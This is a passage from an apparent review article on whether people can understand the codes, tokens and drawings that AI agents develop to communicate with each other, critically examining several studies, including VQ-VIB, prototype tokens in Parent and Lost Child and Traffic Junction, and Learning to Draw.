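With captions, the receiver was right 70% of the time on familiar classes, down from 93%. It had learned from a fixed list of eight points, and the captions lay elsewhere in the space. One-hot agents cannot accept such a message because they have no slot for a word outside their vocabulary. The drop has several likely causes. People wrote "puppy" and "canine" as well as "dog", but also "furry", "small" and "white", which fit several classes. The researchers also picked captions at random from those for the right class, so a receiver looking at a brown dog might get a description of a white one. Captions written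 for the actual target might have worked better.

The receiver scored 56% on new classes, with a standard error of 0.6 points. This is clearly above chance, but a receiver that answered one case in eight correctly and picked at random in the others would do as well. The score is poor even for telling animals from vehicles, since the two new classes were always one of each. Replacing the class name with just "animal" or "vehicle" changed the score from 58% to 60%, so there is no sign that the receiver got anything from the name of a new class beyond its group.

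The trained senders did better than people here, scoring 66% on new classes, and one-hot senders reached 69% with their own tokens. A sender that has never seen a truck can presumably send the token for "car", much as the sender in the 2017 study used "dolphin" for the sea. This works as long as the receiver also treats cars and trucks as similar, even if the token space is not meaningful.

In this direction, the researchers also tested the effect of the special reward by replacing it with a plain one that gave nothing for any wrong answer. Accuracy with captions fell from 56% to 54% on new classes but rose from 70% to 76% on familiar ones. The special reward, which encouraged the agents to treat all animals as similar, had therefore helped slightly with unfamiliar animals but made familiar ones harder to tell apart. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for the maps, so nobody knows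 whether people would have found a clump of animals on a map made by agents with the plain reward.

Together, the two experiments do not show two-way communication, because people read positions that agents had learned without any English, while the agents that read captions used positions taken from English. To communicate in both directions, an agent would need a space that it has shaped for its own purposes but that English phrases also fit into. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* came closer to this by translating between English and a learned code, although the English speakers were simulated. Letting the code become more complex improved the teams' performance, but only until it was about as complex as English. The study used a later method, in which the sender picks the nearest point from a learned list, that Tucker, Levy and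 colleagues introduced in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*. *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) returned to prototype tokens, which people had to work with in a team task.

More recent work on agents that understand people relies less on invented codes. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to describe what they observe in a human-defined language and to interpret such descriptions. These agents did better than agents with emergent codes on a range of tasks and adapted better to new partners. Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, kept the idea of a small space of meanings but built it from natural-language messages written by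 language models, so the agents only had to learn how to act on it. Their agents could interpret messages with wording they had not met before, as receivers had to do in the caption test.

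## Reading vector-quantized tokens from agents trained to compress

In the labelled-map test, tokens for animals lay close together largely because the researchers had designed the reward to treat some mistakes as less serious. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues introduced the Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck (VQ-VIB), a method that groups meanings without a special reward. It penalises agents for every bit of information they send, so they drop distinctions that are of too little use to justify the extra bits. Tucker and colleagues hoped the resulting codes would be closer to human languages, which seem to balance simplicity and informativeness efficiently.

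Human evidence about such codes comes from two kinds of study. Some studies show participants nothing and compare the agents' vocabularies with names that people had already given to colours or objects. One experiment showed people pictures made from the tokens, but asked them to choose a suitable vocabulary, not to decode a message.

### From an input to a codebook entry

Vector quantization replaces a continuous vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors, called a codebook. A VQ-VIB sender uses it in four steps:

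1. Encode the input. A network turns the input x into the centre μ(x) and the spread σ(x) of a cloud of points.
2. Add noise. The sender draws a random point z from that cloud.
3. Snap to the codebook. It finds the entry c that is nearest to z.
4. Send that entry's coordinates to the receiver.

Suppose a photograph of a dog gives a cloud centred on (0.9, 0.2), and the random draw lands on (0.95, 0.12). The codebook has entries at (1.0, 0.1), (0.7, 0.5) and (−0.8, −0.6), which are 0.05, 0.45 and 1.89 away from that point. The sender transmits the nearest entry, (1.0, 0.1). With a wider cloud, the same photograph would sometimes produce (0.7, 0.5).

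Unlike the senders in the map test, which chose a token and then looked up its position, a VQ-VIB sender first chooses a position, which determines the token. Inputs that the network encodes similarly therefore tend to get the same token or neighbouring ones.

Snapping makes training harder for the same reason that choosing a single token did with the map-test agents. The training algorithm gets round this by calculating its adjustments as if the snapping step had passed z through unchanged. Two further terms in the training formula pull codebook entries towards the points that snap to them, and those points towards their entries.

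### The three terms of the objective

The receiver uses the token to play the game, and a decoder network uses it to reconstruct what the sender saw. In simplified form, training maximises

λ_U · E[U] − λ_I · E[‖x − x̂‖²] − λ_C · I(x; c).

The first term is utility, the average reward U from the game. The second is informativeness, measured by how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the input x, whether or not the game requires that detail. The third is complexity, the number of bits a token carries about the input. The weights λ set the importance of each term.

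Calculating I(x; c) exactly is impractical for large problems, so the researchers penalise an upper bound on it. The bound compares the sender's cloud with a standard cloud centred at 0 with a spread of 1. In one dimension, it is the average over inputs of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 5.5 bits for a narrow cloud far from 0 (μ = 2, σ = 0.1) and 0.24 bits for a wide one near 0 (μ = 0.5, σ = 0.8). The penalty draws the clouds together and widens them until the sender can no longer keep similar inputs apart.

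A small example shows the effect on a vocabulary. Suppose that dogs, cats and cars are equally common, and that each picture consists of a single number: 0 for a cat, 1 for a dog and 5 for a car. The receiver chooses between two pictures of different kinds and earns 1 for the right one. With λ_U and λ_I both set to 1, three possible codes score as follows:

| Code | Utility | Reconstruction error | Complexity in bits | Total score |
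|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat, car | 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 1 − 1.58 λ_C |
| Animal, car | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.67 − 0.92 λ_C |
| One token for everything | 0.5 | 4.67 | 0 | −4.17 |

The three-token code is best when λ_C is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 5.3, the agents do better with one token for both the dog and the cat, even though the receiver then has to guess when choosing between them. Above 5.3, the agents do best without communicating.

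Merging cats with cars would save as many bits as merging cats with dogs and lose no more games. But the reconstruction error would be 4.17 instead of 0.17, so the informativeness term favours grouping cats with dogs as "animal". The groups therefore depend on how the system represents its inputs. The agents may give a single token to two things that the network represents similarly but people see as different.

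### Merged tokens and blurred tokens

A larger complexity penalty does not guarantee a smaller vocabulary. In the example, the sender could keep two tokens for animals and pick between them at random for both dogs and cats. Each token would then carry exactly as much information as "animal" does, and the total score would be the same, but a person would have to learn two words with the same meaning.

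Tucker and colleagues added a small term to break such ties. As they increased the penalty, their agents used fewer tokens, although the codebook stayed the same size. In a game about colours, for example, the tokens for yellow and orange merged.

In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) found that a version of VQ-VIB without the tie-breaking term kept using many tokens even as the penalty rose. Each token became vaguer, until it could stand for almost any input.

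They therefore built a variant that penalises uncertainty about which token to use. If an agent is equally likely to use either of two tokens for a photograph of a dog, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and if it always uses the same token, the uncertainty is 0. With this penalty, the number of tokens in use did fall. This difference mattered a great deal when people looked at the tokens.

### Comparing the agents' vocabularies with human naming

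Tucker and colleagues tested their agents on the 330 colour samples of the World Color Survey, which records how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies name colours. The sender described a colour, and the receiver chose between that colour and another. The researchers trained agents over a range of complexity penalties and found the agent code most similar to each human language.

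The average dissimilarity was 0.16 (lower means more alike), compared with 0.42 for agents trained only to win the game. Pressure to be informative and simple therefore made the agents divide up the colours much more like people do.

The score of 0.16 does not show that people could read the tokens, because the measure compares only the boundaries between colour categories. A stranger would still need to find out which token goes with which category. Agents with one-hot tokens also scored 0.16.

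The positions of VQ-VIB tokens might help with that. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports that the distance between two tokens closely followed the distance between their colours (r² = 0.97). The figure is hard to interpret, because one-hot agents reached 0.76 although their tokens are all equally far apart. The agents also received the colours as coordinates in a space designed to match perceived colour differences, so some of the likeness to human perception came from the input. A labelled map of colour tokens would be a natural test for human participants, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

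Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, made a similar comparison with everyday photographs. They used ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 pictures. About 36 English speakers had named the main object in each picture. The agents saw two objects from the same picture, and the receiver had to work out which one the sender meant. The researchers trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights and up to 3,000 tokens, then compared the results with English, which used roughly 400 words for the same objects.

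| What training rewarded | Difference from English in vocabulary size | Mismatch with English naming (0 to 1) | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 559 words | 0.84 | 95% |
| Informativeness only | 1,687 words | 0.60 | 83% |
| Low complexity only | 381 words | 0.99 | 58% |
| The mixture closest to English | 22 words | 0.55 | 72% |

(A receiver guessing at random would win 50% of games.)

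The best mixture put 98% of the weight on informativeness, 1.5% on low complexity and 0.5% on utility. It produced a vocabulary close in size to the English one, but the mismatch was still large at 0.55, though it fell to 0.45 for objects typical of their categories. The researchers chose this mixture because it fitted the English data best, so its scores show what the method can achieve with a human language as a guide. Without such data, a designer wouldn't know which weights to use.

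Agents using the most English-like code won 72% of games, compared with 95% for agents using the code trained for utility alone. Gualdoni and colleagues point out that people limited to single words don't achieve maximum success on this kind of task either. The English-like code could still be the better choice for a team with a human member if people can learn it more easily. This seems plausible, since tokens with roughly English meanings should be easier to remember than tokens with unfamiliar meanings. But the comparison with English can't settle the question, because the English speakers in ManyNames only named objects and never saw a token.

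### Choosing a vocabulary with the right amount of detail

Peng and colleagues did show tokens to participants. They trained their networks on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, such as coats, sandals and bags. The networks were parts of a single system rather than partners in a game. An encoder turned each picture into a codebook entry, which other parts of the system used to classify and reconstruct the picture.

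The researchers wanted to reuse these networks for new tasks with very few labelled examples. With only one example each of tops, shoes and other items, networks with an intermediate level of detail worked best, reaching about 70% accuracy. More detailed networks split the classes too finely, for instance by using separate tokens for two kinds of handbag, while coarser ones lost necessary distinctions. Automatic methods were poor at finding the right level with so little data, so the researchers tested whether people could choose it.

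Eighty native English speakers, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, were divided into four groups of 20. Each participant read a list of clothing categories and chose which of four computer programs would be best at sorting clothes into them. The programs were snapshots of one network at different stages of training. Half of the participants saw a graph of the reconstruction error during training. The others saw pictures that each program's decoder had produced from its codebook entries. A token for shirts, for example, would appear as a picture of a shirt.

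Participants were instructed to pick the program that used the fewest pictures while still telling the required categories apart. Two worked examples illustrated the rule.

The three questions came in random order. One asked for tops, shoes and other items, and the right answer was the program with an intermediate level of detail. The most detailed program was the right answer to the other two, which asked for all ten original classes and for three odd groups, one of which combined pullovers, dresses and sneakers.

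| Network and display | Tops, shoes, other | Ten classes | Three odd groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variant, pictures of tokens | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| New variant, error graph | 10% | 70% | 85% |
| Earlier VQ-VIB, pictures of tokens | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Earlier VQ-VIB, error graph | 10% | 80% | 85% |

(Chance is 25% throughout.)

The 55% in the first row is 11 of 20 people, which Peng and colleagues compare with the 2 of 20 who were right with the error graph (p < 0.01). The graph is a weak baseline because it probably led people to choose the program with the lowest error, which was wrong for this question. Chance is a fairer baseline, and guessing would produce 11 or more correct answers out of 20 only about 0.4% of the time, so the pictures almost certainly helped. It is less clear how much they helped, because a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 32% to 77%. The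 paper gives a standard error of 6 points, but it should be about 11 for 20 right-or-wrong answers.

High scores on the other two questions are weak evidence about the pictures, since people did nearly as well or better with the graph. They do help rule out the possibility that everyone just counted pictures. Someone who did that would have chosen the same program for both questions with three groups and got one of them wrong. In the group that saw the new variant's pictures, 11 people were right on the first question and 18 on the last, so at least 9 of the 20 were right on both. Some of them may have been lucky, but others must have looked at what the pictures showed.

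Only 2 of 20 people found the right level of detail with pictures from the earlier VQ-VIB, probably because its tokens had blurred instead of merging. A coarser program therefore did not show a smaller set of clear pictures. Two ways of limiting information can thus have similar formulas but produce very different results for a person to inspect.

Participants in the experiment judged whether a vocabulary made the distinctions that a task required. This did not test decoding, because they never had to say what a token meant or use one to pick out an item. The decoder had already turned every token into a picture, which served as the anchor, and recognising a picture of a shoe requires no knowledge of the code. Being able to judge a vocabulary is useful for choosing a machine partner, but someone could do it and still be unable to understand any of that partner's messages.

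### Later work on codebook tokens

No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have had people decode vector-quantized tokens that agents developed to communicate with each other. The closest experiment concerns a codebook for the internal workings of a language model. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), 14 people saw word clouds made from the words that belonged to a codebook entry. Each cloud came from a film review that the participants did not see, and they guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative.

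The participants' guesses matched the model's classification in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for word clouds from an older clustering method and 50% by chance. The 266 guesses covered only 19 sentences, and participants nearly always agreed with each other, so the evidence is closer to 15 right answers out of 19, against 10 out of 19 for the word clouds. As in the 2017 crowd test, people were reading English words, which the experiment shows were a good guide to the model's decision. The codebook entry itself would have meant nothing to them.

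Other researchers have examined codebooks without human participants. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) uses statistical tests to check whether the symbols for video clips change when physical conditions do. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024), Eaton, Balloch and colleagues studied an agent that plays Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They located the parts of the screen that mattered most for each of the agent's 512 codes and measured how similar those parts were to one another. A few codes consistently matched things such as grass, water or stone, but most were hardly more consistent than randomly chosen pieces of the screen.

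Eaton and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agent describes each image with a combination of codes, so no single code has to stand for one thing. VQ-VIB senders avoid this problem by transmitting one token at a time. But the result suggests that a finite list of tokens isn't enough to make a code readable.

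## Learning an agent's tokens by working with it

Participants in the earlier experiments could rely on English words, a labelled map or pictures. A person who joins a team of agents may have none of these and need to learn the code while working with them. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues paired each person with an agent and let the person work out its tokens through play. Teams did better with prototype tokens than with one-hot tokens when the person was the sender, but there was no clear difference when the person was the receiver. In a second experiment, a program translated the messages for the players, and the researchers tested how often agents should send them.

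### Nine tokens for 81 squares

The first experiment used a game called Parent and Lost Child. A parent and a child start at random places on a 9 × 9 grid. The child sends one token to indicate where it is, and the parent, who can see only nearby squares, has 20 steps to reach it.

The researchers first trained agents to play the game with each other. The agents used nine prototype tokens, each for a different patch of the grid. Tokens that were close together in the token space tended to refer to nearby patches, and the distance between two tokens accounted for about half of the variation in the distance between the places they stood for (r² ≈ 0.5).

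Each participant then took the place of one of the agents, for 20 trials as the child and 20 as the parent, with the order varying between participants. As the child, they picked one of the numbered tokens and then watched a replay of the agent's search. As the parent, they saw the agent's token and moved with the arrow keys. Nothing on the screen explained what any token meant.

The screen showed the tokens as points on a plane, with similar tokens near each other. Positions in this layout did not match positions in the grid. For example, two tokens at the bottom right both stood for places in the upper part of the grid. Participants had to discover how the layout related to the grid, but after that, each token they learned was a clue to its neighbours. If the layout had been a perfect copy of the 3 × 3 grid of patches, turned or flipped, there would have been only eight possible orientations,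 and learning two neighbouring corners would have been enough to work out the rest. If the layout had carried no information, there would have been 9! = 362,880 ways to match the nine tokens with the nine patches, and participants would have had to learn them one at a time. The agents' layout was somewhere between these extremes.

Other participants worked with one-hot tokens. The researchers put these in the same positions on the screen but shuffled which token went where for each participant. Both groups therefore saw similar screens, but only the prototype group could learn anything from a token's position.

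The shuffled layout is a careful control, but people may assume that neighbouring tokens have related meanings and be misled by it. Part of any advantage for prototype tokens could then come from the layout hurting the one-hot group's performance. A third group given a plain list of tokens would have shown how large that part was.

### A gain for senders and none for readers

Karten and colleagues recruited 106 people through Mechanical Turk and Prolific and removed 30 who did not finish or failed an attention check. The remaining 76 produced these results:

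| Person's role | Steps with prototype tokens | Steps with one-hot tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles together | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Child (sends a token) | 13.09 | 14.54 |
| Parent (reads a token) | about 12.4 | about 12.7 |

(Fewer steps are better. The figures for the parent are estimates from the other two rows, assuming that both roles count equally.)

Overall, teams with prototype tokens needed 0.9 fewer steps than teams with one-hot tokens (p = .017). Nearly all of this difference came from trials in which the person was the child, where the gap was about 1.5 steps (p = .001, d = .83). An effect of that size means that a typical sender with prototype tokens did better than roughly 80% of senders with one-hot tokens. When people were the parent, the difference was not significant. The share of trials in which the parent found the child followed the same pattern.

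The researchers attribute this to a difference in how people and agents search. An agent follows the token it receives, so a badly chosen token sends it to the wrong place and may make the team fail the trial. A person who gets an unhelpful token keeps exploring. Good tokens therefore matter more when the agent is the parent.

Participants' average of about 12 steps doesn't show that the tokens helped them. A rough calculation suggests that a parent could match it by exploring alone. Suppose that the parent can see one square in every direction and starts in the centre. By spiralling outwards, it uncovers three new squares with each step and sees the whole grid after 24. If failed trials count as 20 steps, it will take about 12 steps on average to reach the child, compared with about six if it knew exactly where the child was. Participants may well have got some help from the tokens, since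 most starting points are less convenient and few people search so methodically.

The two groups of readers may have understood the tokens equally well or equally badly. A group that played without tokens would have settled this, but the experiment had none. The researchers could also have asked parents, before they moved, to click on the part of the grid they thought the token meant. With 76 people, the test would probably have missed any difference much smaller than 0.65 standard deviations, so the readers with prototype tokens may even have understood them somewhat better.

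The experiment found no benefit from meaningful positions when people played the parent, the role that involves decoding the agents' tokens. Karten and colleagues nevertheless concluded that prototype tokens are interpretable to people. Their results better support the claim that people choose more useful tokens to send when the layout has some order. Sending still takes a form of understanding, since a sender has to connect places with tokens, but it is easier than decoding in some respects. A sender can reuse a token that worked before, and the replay shows directly how the agent responded to it. A small error also matters less with prototype tokens, because a neighbouring token will usually bring the agent close to the child.

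The result also seems to come from a single trained code, since the researchers describe only one set of nine prototype tokens. In the labelled-map test, one of five maps did not help people, so another training run could have produced a larger effect or none.

### Faster choices without faster searches

Reaction time, meaning how long people took to choose a token or a move, fell over the 20 trials in both roles, but the trend was weak. The correlation between trial number and reaction time was −.24 for parents and −.17 for children, so trial number accounted for about 6% and 3% of the variation. The researchers did not observe teams finding the child in fewer steps as the trials went on, which would have been the clearest sign of learning.

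Among people playing the child, the trend toward faster choices was stronger with prototype tokens (r = −.24) than with one-hot tokens (r = −.08). The researchers took this as evidence that prototype tokens are quicker to learn and less tiring to use. People get faster at almost any repeated task, including finding buttons on a screen, so a speed-up alone is weak evidence about the code. The difference between the groups is more informative because their screens looked alike. But faster choices are not necessarily better, and people in the one-hot group may have kept hesitating because their layout made no sense.

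Twenty trials may also have been too few for a learning curve to appear. If the child is equally likely to be in any of the nine patches, a participant will come across about eight of them in 20 trials. Only about 12 trials will then repeat an earlier patch, and in the one-hot group the rest are all new. Participants could also have learned some tokens in their first role and used them in the second, which would flatten the curve further. The study shows that the type of token affects how well a new human sender does, but it cannot show how long a person needs to master the code.

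People may also need more practice with other kinds of signal. In a side experiment with sketches drawn by agents, *Learning to Draw* (2021) found that feedback over 30 games significantly improved people's performance only with the least recognisable drawings.

### How many messages a person can use

The second experiment used Traffic Junction, a game in which cars that cannot see each other cross a two-lane intersection. A participant drove one car along a fixed route and chose at each step whether to go or brake. Five to nine cars driven by agents were already there when the participant's car entered.

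A program that the researchers call a "ghost" agent translated the messages into black warning triangles, so participants did not have to interpret tokens. The triangles marked squares where another car might be. A token often stood for several squares in a lane, so the triangles showed likely positions, not certain ones. The researchers translated the messages to separate the effect of message frequency from the difficulty of learning the code. The experiment therefore tests workload, and a high score is not evidence that people can decode the tokens.

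The researchers trained agents under different message budgets, adjusting the reward so that each agent sent messages in about the intended share of time steps. Three groups of participants played with agents that had budgets of 100%, 50% and 30%. The analysis included 126 of the 142 people recruited.

| Message budget | Successful trials | Average progress | Reaction time | Success of agent-only teams |
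|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.6% | 11.23 | 1.12 s | 95.9% |
| 50% | 80.1% | 11.74 | 0.98 s | 94.7% |
| 30% | 79.1% | 11.57 | 1.16 s | 93.1% |

(A trial was successful if the participant's car arrived without a collision. The last column comes from separate runs at medium difficulty and is useful mainly for its trend.)

People did about five points better when the agents sent fewer messages, while agent-only teams did slightly worse. This may be because an agent can take in every message without effort, but a person has to look at each new triangle and decide whether it matters. The researchers had also found that agents often sent a token that carried no information, and estimated that at least 30% of messages were unnecessary.

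The evidence for a difference in success is weaker than the p-value of .026 indicates, because the calculation treats all 2,408 trials as independent, although each participant contributed about 19 of them. The labelled-map test has the same problem. If stable differences in driving skill between participants accounted for just over 1% of the variation in success, a corrected p-value would be above .05. The comparison of steps in Parent and Lost Child avoids this problem because it used each person's average.

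The groups also differed in more than the number of messages, because each message budget required its own trained agents, which had their own tokens and may have driven differently. A cleaner test would use one set of agents and hide some of their messages from the player.

The reaction times also don't fit the workload explanation very well. Karten and colleagues treat reaction time as a measure of mental effort, and they suggest that frequent messages overload people and rare ones are hard to remember. Reaction times were lowest at intermediate message frequencies, which makes an upright U rather than the inverted U they describe. But people with the 30% budget were about as slow as those with the 100% budget and still succeeded more often. If slow reactions reflect a heavy load, something other than a lighter load must have helped the 30% group.

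*Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams* (Karten, 2023), a thesis that covers both experiments, concludes that people work best with agents that combine prototype-style tokens with a low message rate. No group tested that combination with people reading the tokens themselves. Someone still learning a code might want more messages, since each one is a chance to learn.

Later studies of messages in ordinary language suggest that the best amount of communication depends on the task. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers in a simulated kitchen with an agent based on a language model. Teams in which both partners could send messages did worse than teams with one-way messages or none, and most participants felt that messages added to their burden. They could see what the agent was doing, so they needed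 messages less than the blind drivers in Traffic Junction did. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) suggests that too little communication can also be a problem. As the task got harder, all-human teams communicated slightly more and mixed teams less, which may have contributed to the mixed teams' lower performance. The study did not control how much people communicated, so the lower performance could also have caused the drop in communication.

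### Sending with a glossary and reading with feedback

A few other experiments help to distinguish sending messages from reading them. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Li, Zhou and colleagues let a person choose messages for one of four predators hunting prey on a 7 × 7 grid. At least two predators had to be next to a prey to catch it, but they could not see each other, so they depended on messages. Each message was four bits, such as 1001, so there were 16 possible messages.

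The person could look up these strings instead of learning them. The researchers had collected many situations from the agents' games and plotted them so that similar ones formed clusters, each labelled with the message the agents had sent. During play, a program marked the current situation on the plot with a cross, and the person picked the most likely message from the nearby labels. The team scored somewhat lower than when the agent chose its own messages, but higher than with random messages.

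This shows that a glossary of the agents' past behaviour is good enough for sending messages. It reveals little about human ability, because a program could also pick the nearest label. The evidence is also thin, because the human result averages 20 episodes, compared with 200 for the other two, and Li and colleagues don't state how many people took part. The other three predators still chose their own messages, which limited the damage a poor human choice could do.

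The closest experiment in which people learn to read an agent's signals with feedback comes from robotics. In *LIMIT*, Christie and Losey (2023) trained a neural network to choose signals that tell a person where a lost phone is. The network learns a model of how people move in response to signals, then adjusts the signals so that a decoder could infer the phone's location from the person's movements. This doesn't require telling the network that the person is looking for a phone. But if a person always goes left when the phone is on the right, their movements still reveal the location perfectly, so the training objective doesn't favor changing the signals. The person has to notice the mistake and reverse their interpretation.

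In an online test, 37 people saw two coloured bars, clicked where they thought the phone was, and then saw its true position. They made nine guesses with the trained signals and nine with signals from a random formula, and guessed closer to the phone with the trained signals (p < .05). Unlike the parent's step count in Parent and Lost Child, the distance between a guess and the phone directly measures how well people understood the signals, because they couldn't make up for a misunderstanding by searching. The network had trained only with simulated people, so its signals were as new to the participants as an agent's tokens would be.

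In a second test, 11 people used sounds, lights or air pressure to find a hidden position, and the signals also changed during the session. Christie and Losey compared their method with one that had access to the person's goal. With lights, people got closer to the target using the new method. With sounds and air pressure, they were no more accurate but took shorter routes and less time. The researchers plotted one participant's results as an example, and that person's errors with the lights fell after about four rounds. Both the person and the interface were adapting by then, so human learning alone can't explain the improvement. *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* (2024) added assumptions about which signals people find natural, and its 15 participants preferred the resulting interfaces and did better with them.

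Some researchers have tried to remove the need to learn a code. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), including three of Karten's co-authors, trained agents to align their messages with human language in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*. Toquebiau and colleagues, whose agents learn a small set of English words, tested human-agent interaction by inserting messages such as "north" by hand. The agents generally became more likely to move in the direction named, although the effect of "west" was less clear because they already tended to go left. The researchers recruited no participants, so the test shows that the agents respond to the words but not how well a person would work with them.

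## Recognising what an agent has drawn

A drawing can refer to a thing by looking like it. Infants recognise line drawings of familiar objects, and so do people in remote regions with no tradition of making pictures, according to research cited in *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication* (2019). If agents drew pictures instead of sending tokens, people might understand the messages without a glossary, a labelled map or practice.

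In *Learning to Draw* (2021), Daniela Mihai and Jonathon Hare found that having agents communicate by drawing did not by itself make the drawings recognisable to people. When the agents had learned only to win a referential game, people matched their drawings to the right photograph in 8.3% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. When training also rewarded likeness to the photograph, people were right in 38.3% of cases.

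### From a photograph to 20 lines

The agents used photographs from STL-10, a collection of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. In the basic game, the sender saw one photograph and drew 20 straight black lines on a white square. The receiver saw the drawing and had to pick the sender's photograph out of 100.

The sender makes a drawing in four steps:

1. A vision network called VGG16, already trained to classify photographs, extracts features from the picture.
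2. A further layer compresses these features into 64 numbers.
3. A small network turns the 64 numbers into 80, four for each line. These are the horizontal and vertical positions of the line's two ends.
4. A drawing program turns the 80 numbers into a picture.

Positions run from −1 to 1, with 0 at the centre. For example, the numbers (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) give a horizontal line through the centre that spans half the width of the canvas.

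With an ordinary drawing program, the last step would cause the same training problem as choosing a single token, because each pixel would be either black or white and moving a line by a tiny amount would usually change nothing. Mihai and Hare solved this by giving the lines soft edges. For each pixel, their program finds the distance Dᵢ to the nearest point on line i, and then calculates how dark that line makes the pixel:

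Rᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ²), with σ² = 0.0005.

The brightness of the pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, is the product of what each line leaves over:

S = (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − R₂₀).

On a canvas 96 pixels wide, each pixel is about 0.021 across. A pixel on the line has a brightness of 0. One pixel away the brightness is 0.58, and two pixels away it is 0.97, which is almost white. If the line moves slightly towards a pixel, that pixel becomes slightly darker. The algorithm can therefore calculate how each of the 80 numbers affects the drawing, and how the drawing affects the receiver's choice.

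### A loss for winning and a loss for likeness

Training adjusts the agents to reduce a number called the loss. The receiver gives each photograph j a score xⱼ for how well it fits the drawing, and picks the photograph with the highest score. If y is the target, the game loss is

l_game = Σ max(0, 1 − x_y + xⱼ), summed over all the distractors j.

Suppose the target scores 2.0 and two distractors score 1.5 and 0.3. The first distractor adds max(0, 1 − 2.0 + 1.5) = 0.5 to the loss, and the second adds nothing. The receiver would already choose correctly, but training continues until the target scores at least one point higher than every distractor.

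This formula does not reward drawings for being recognisable to people. A drawing can be any tangle of lines as long as the receiver can connect it with the right photograph, so the relabelling argument applies to drawings almost as much as to symbols. Mihai and Hare compared the results to hash codes, which are strings that a computer calculates from files to identify them and which look nothing like the files' contents.

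They therefore added a perceptual loss, a training penalty that makes a drawing's features resemble those of the photograph. The vision network processes a picture in stages, and after each stage it has a list of features for every position on a grid. The program takes these lists for the drawing and the photograph after five of the stages, scales each list to length 1 and compares them:

l_perceptual = Σₗ (wₗ/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖Ŝₗ(p) − P̂ₗ(p)‖².

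Here Ŝₗ(p) and P̂ₗ(p) are the scaled features of the drawing and the photograph at position p after stage l, Nₗ is the number of positions, and wₗ is the weight of that stage. With only two features, if the photograph had (0.6, 0.8) at some position, a drawing with (0.8, 0.6) there would add 0.08 to the inner sum, and one with (1, 0) would add 0.80. Training reduces the total of l_game and l_perceptual.

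When the researchers compared only the features from the first or second stage, they still could not recognise the drawings. Comparing features from the later stages gave the drawings more structure.

A drawing also has to resemble the right thing for people to recognise what it refers to. In a side experiment with photographs of faces, Mihai and Hare replaced the perceptual loss with one that made every drawing resemble the same picture of a dog. The agents still identified the right face in 69.2% of games, and in 98.9% when the dog loss had a hundredth of the weight. A person looking at these drawings could not have told which face was meant.

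### The human pilot

In the test with people, a web page showed a drawing and ten photographs, and the participant clicked on the photograph that seemed to match. Six people played without feedback. Another six played the same games, but after each choice the page showed whether they were right and marked the correct photograph. Each person played 150 games, 30 in each of five settings, for a total of 1,800.

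Three settings used the basic game, in which the target was the photograph that the sender saw and the distractors could belong to the same class. The other two used object-class games, in which the ten photographs all came from different classes and the target was a different photograph of the same class as the one the sender saw.

| Game, training and number of lines | Agent receiver | People, no feedback | People, no feedback (right class) | People, feedback | People, feedback (right class) |
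|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, game loss only, 20 | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| Basic, both losses, 20 | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% | 37.8% | 54.4% |
| Basic, both losses, 50 | 100% | 37.2% | 47.8% | 42.8% | 52.2% |
| Object-class, both losses, 20 | 83.3% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| Object-class, both losses, 50 | 90.0% | 38.9% | 38.9% | 41.7% | 41.7% |

(Chance is 10% for the right photograph. In the object-class games, the right photograph and the right class are the same thing.)

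The difference between the first two rows is the main result. With the game loss alone, the agents had a perfect score, but people did no better than chance. Adding the perceptual loss lowered the agents' score by two games out of 30 and raised the human score by 30 points.

In the basic game, a random click lands on the right class about 19% of the time, because the nine distractors include on average 0.9 photographs of the target's class. This makes the 55.6% for the right class less impressive than it would be if chance were 10%. The people who scored 15.0% with the game loss alone did no better than chance, so they had not recognised even the broad type of object.

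There is little sign that people could read anything beyond the class from the better drawings. They chose the right class in 55.6% of games and the right photograph in 38.3%. Someone who recognised the class in 45% of the drawings and then picked at random among the photographs of that class, and who guessed blindly on the rest, would score 55% and 35%.

The agent receiver found the right photograph in 93.3% of games. Someone who recognised the class every time, but nothing more, would find it in only about 65%. The drawings must therefore have contained information about the particular photograph that the agent could use and people mostly could not. Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues likewise found that machine-written captions helped a neural receiver far more than they helped people.

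### Drawings that became symbols

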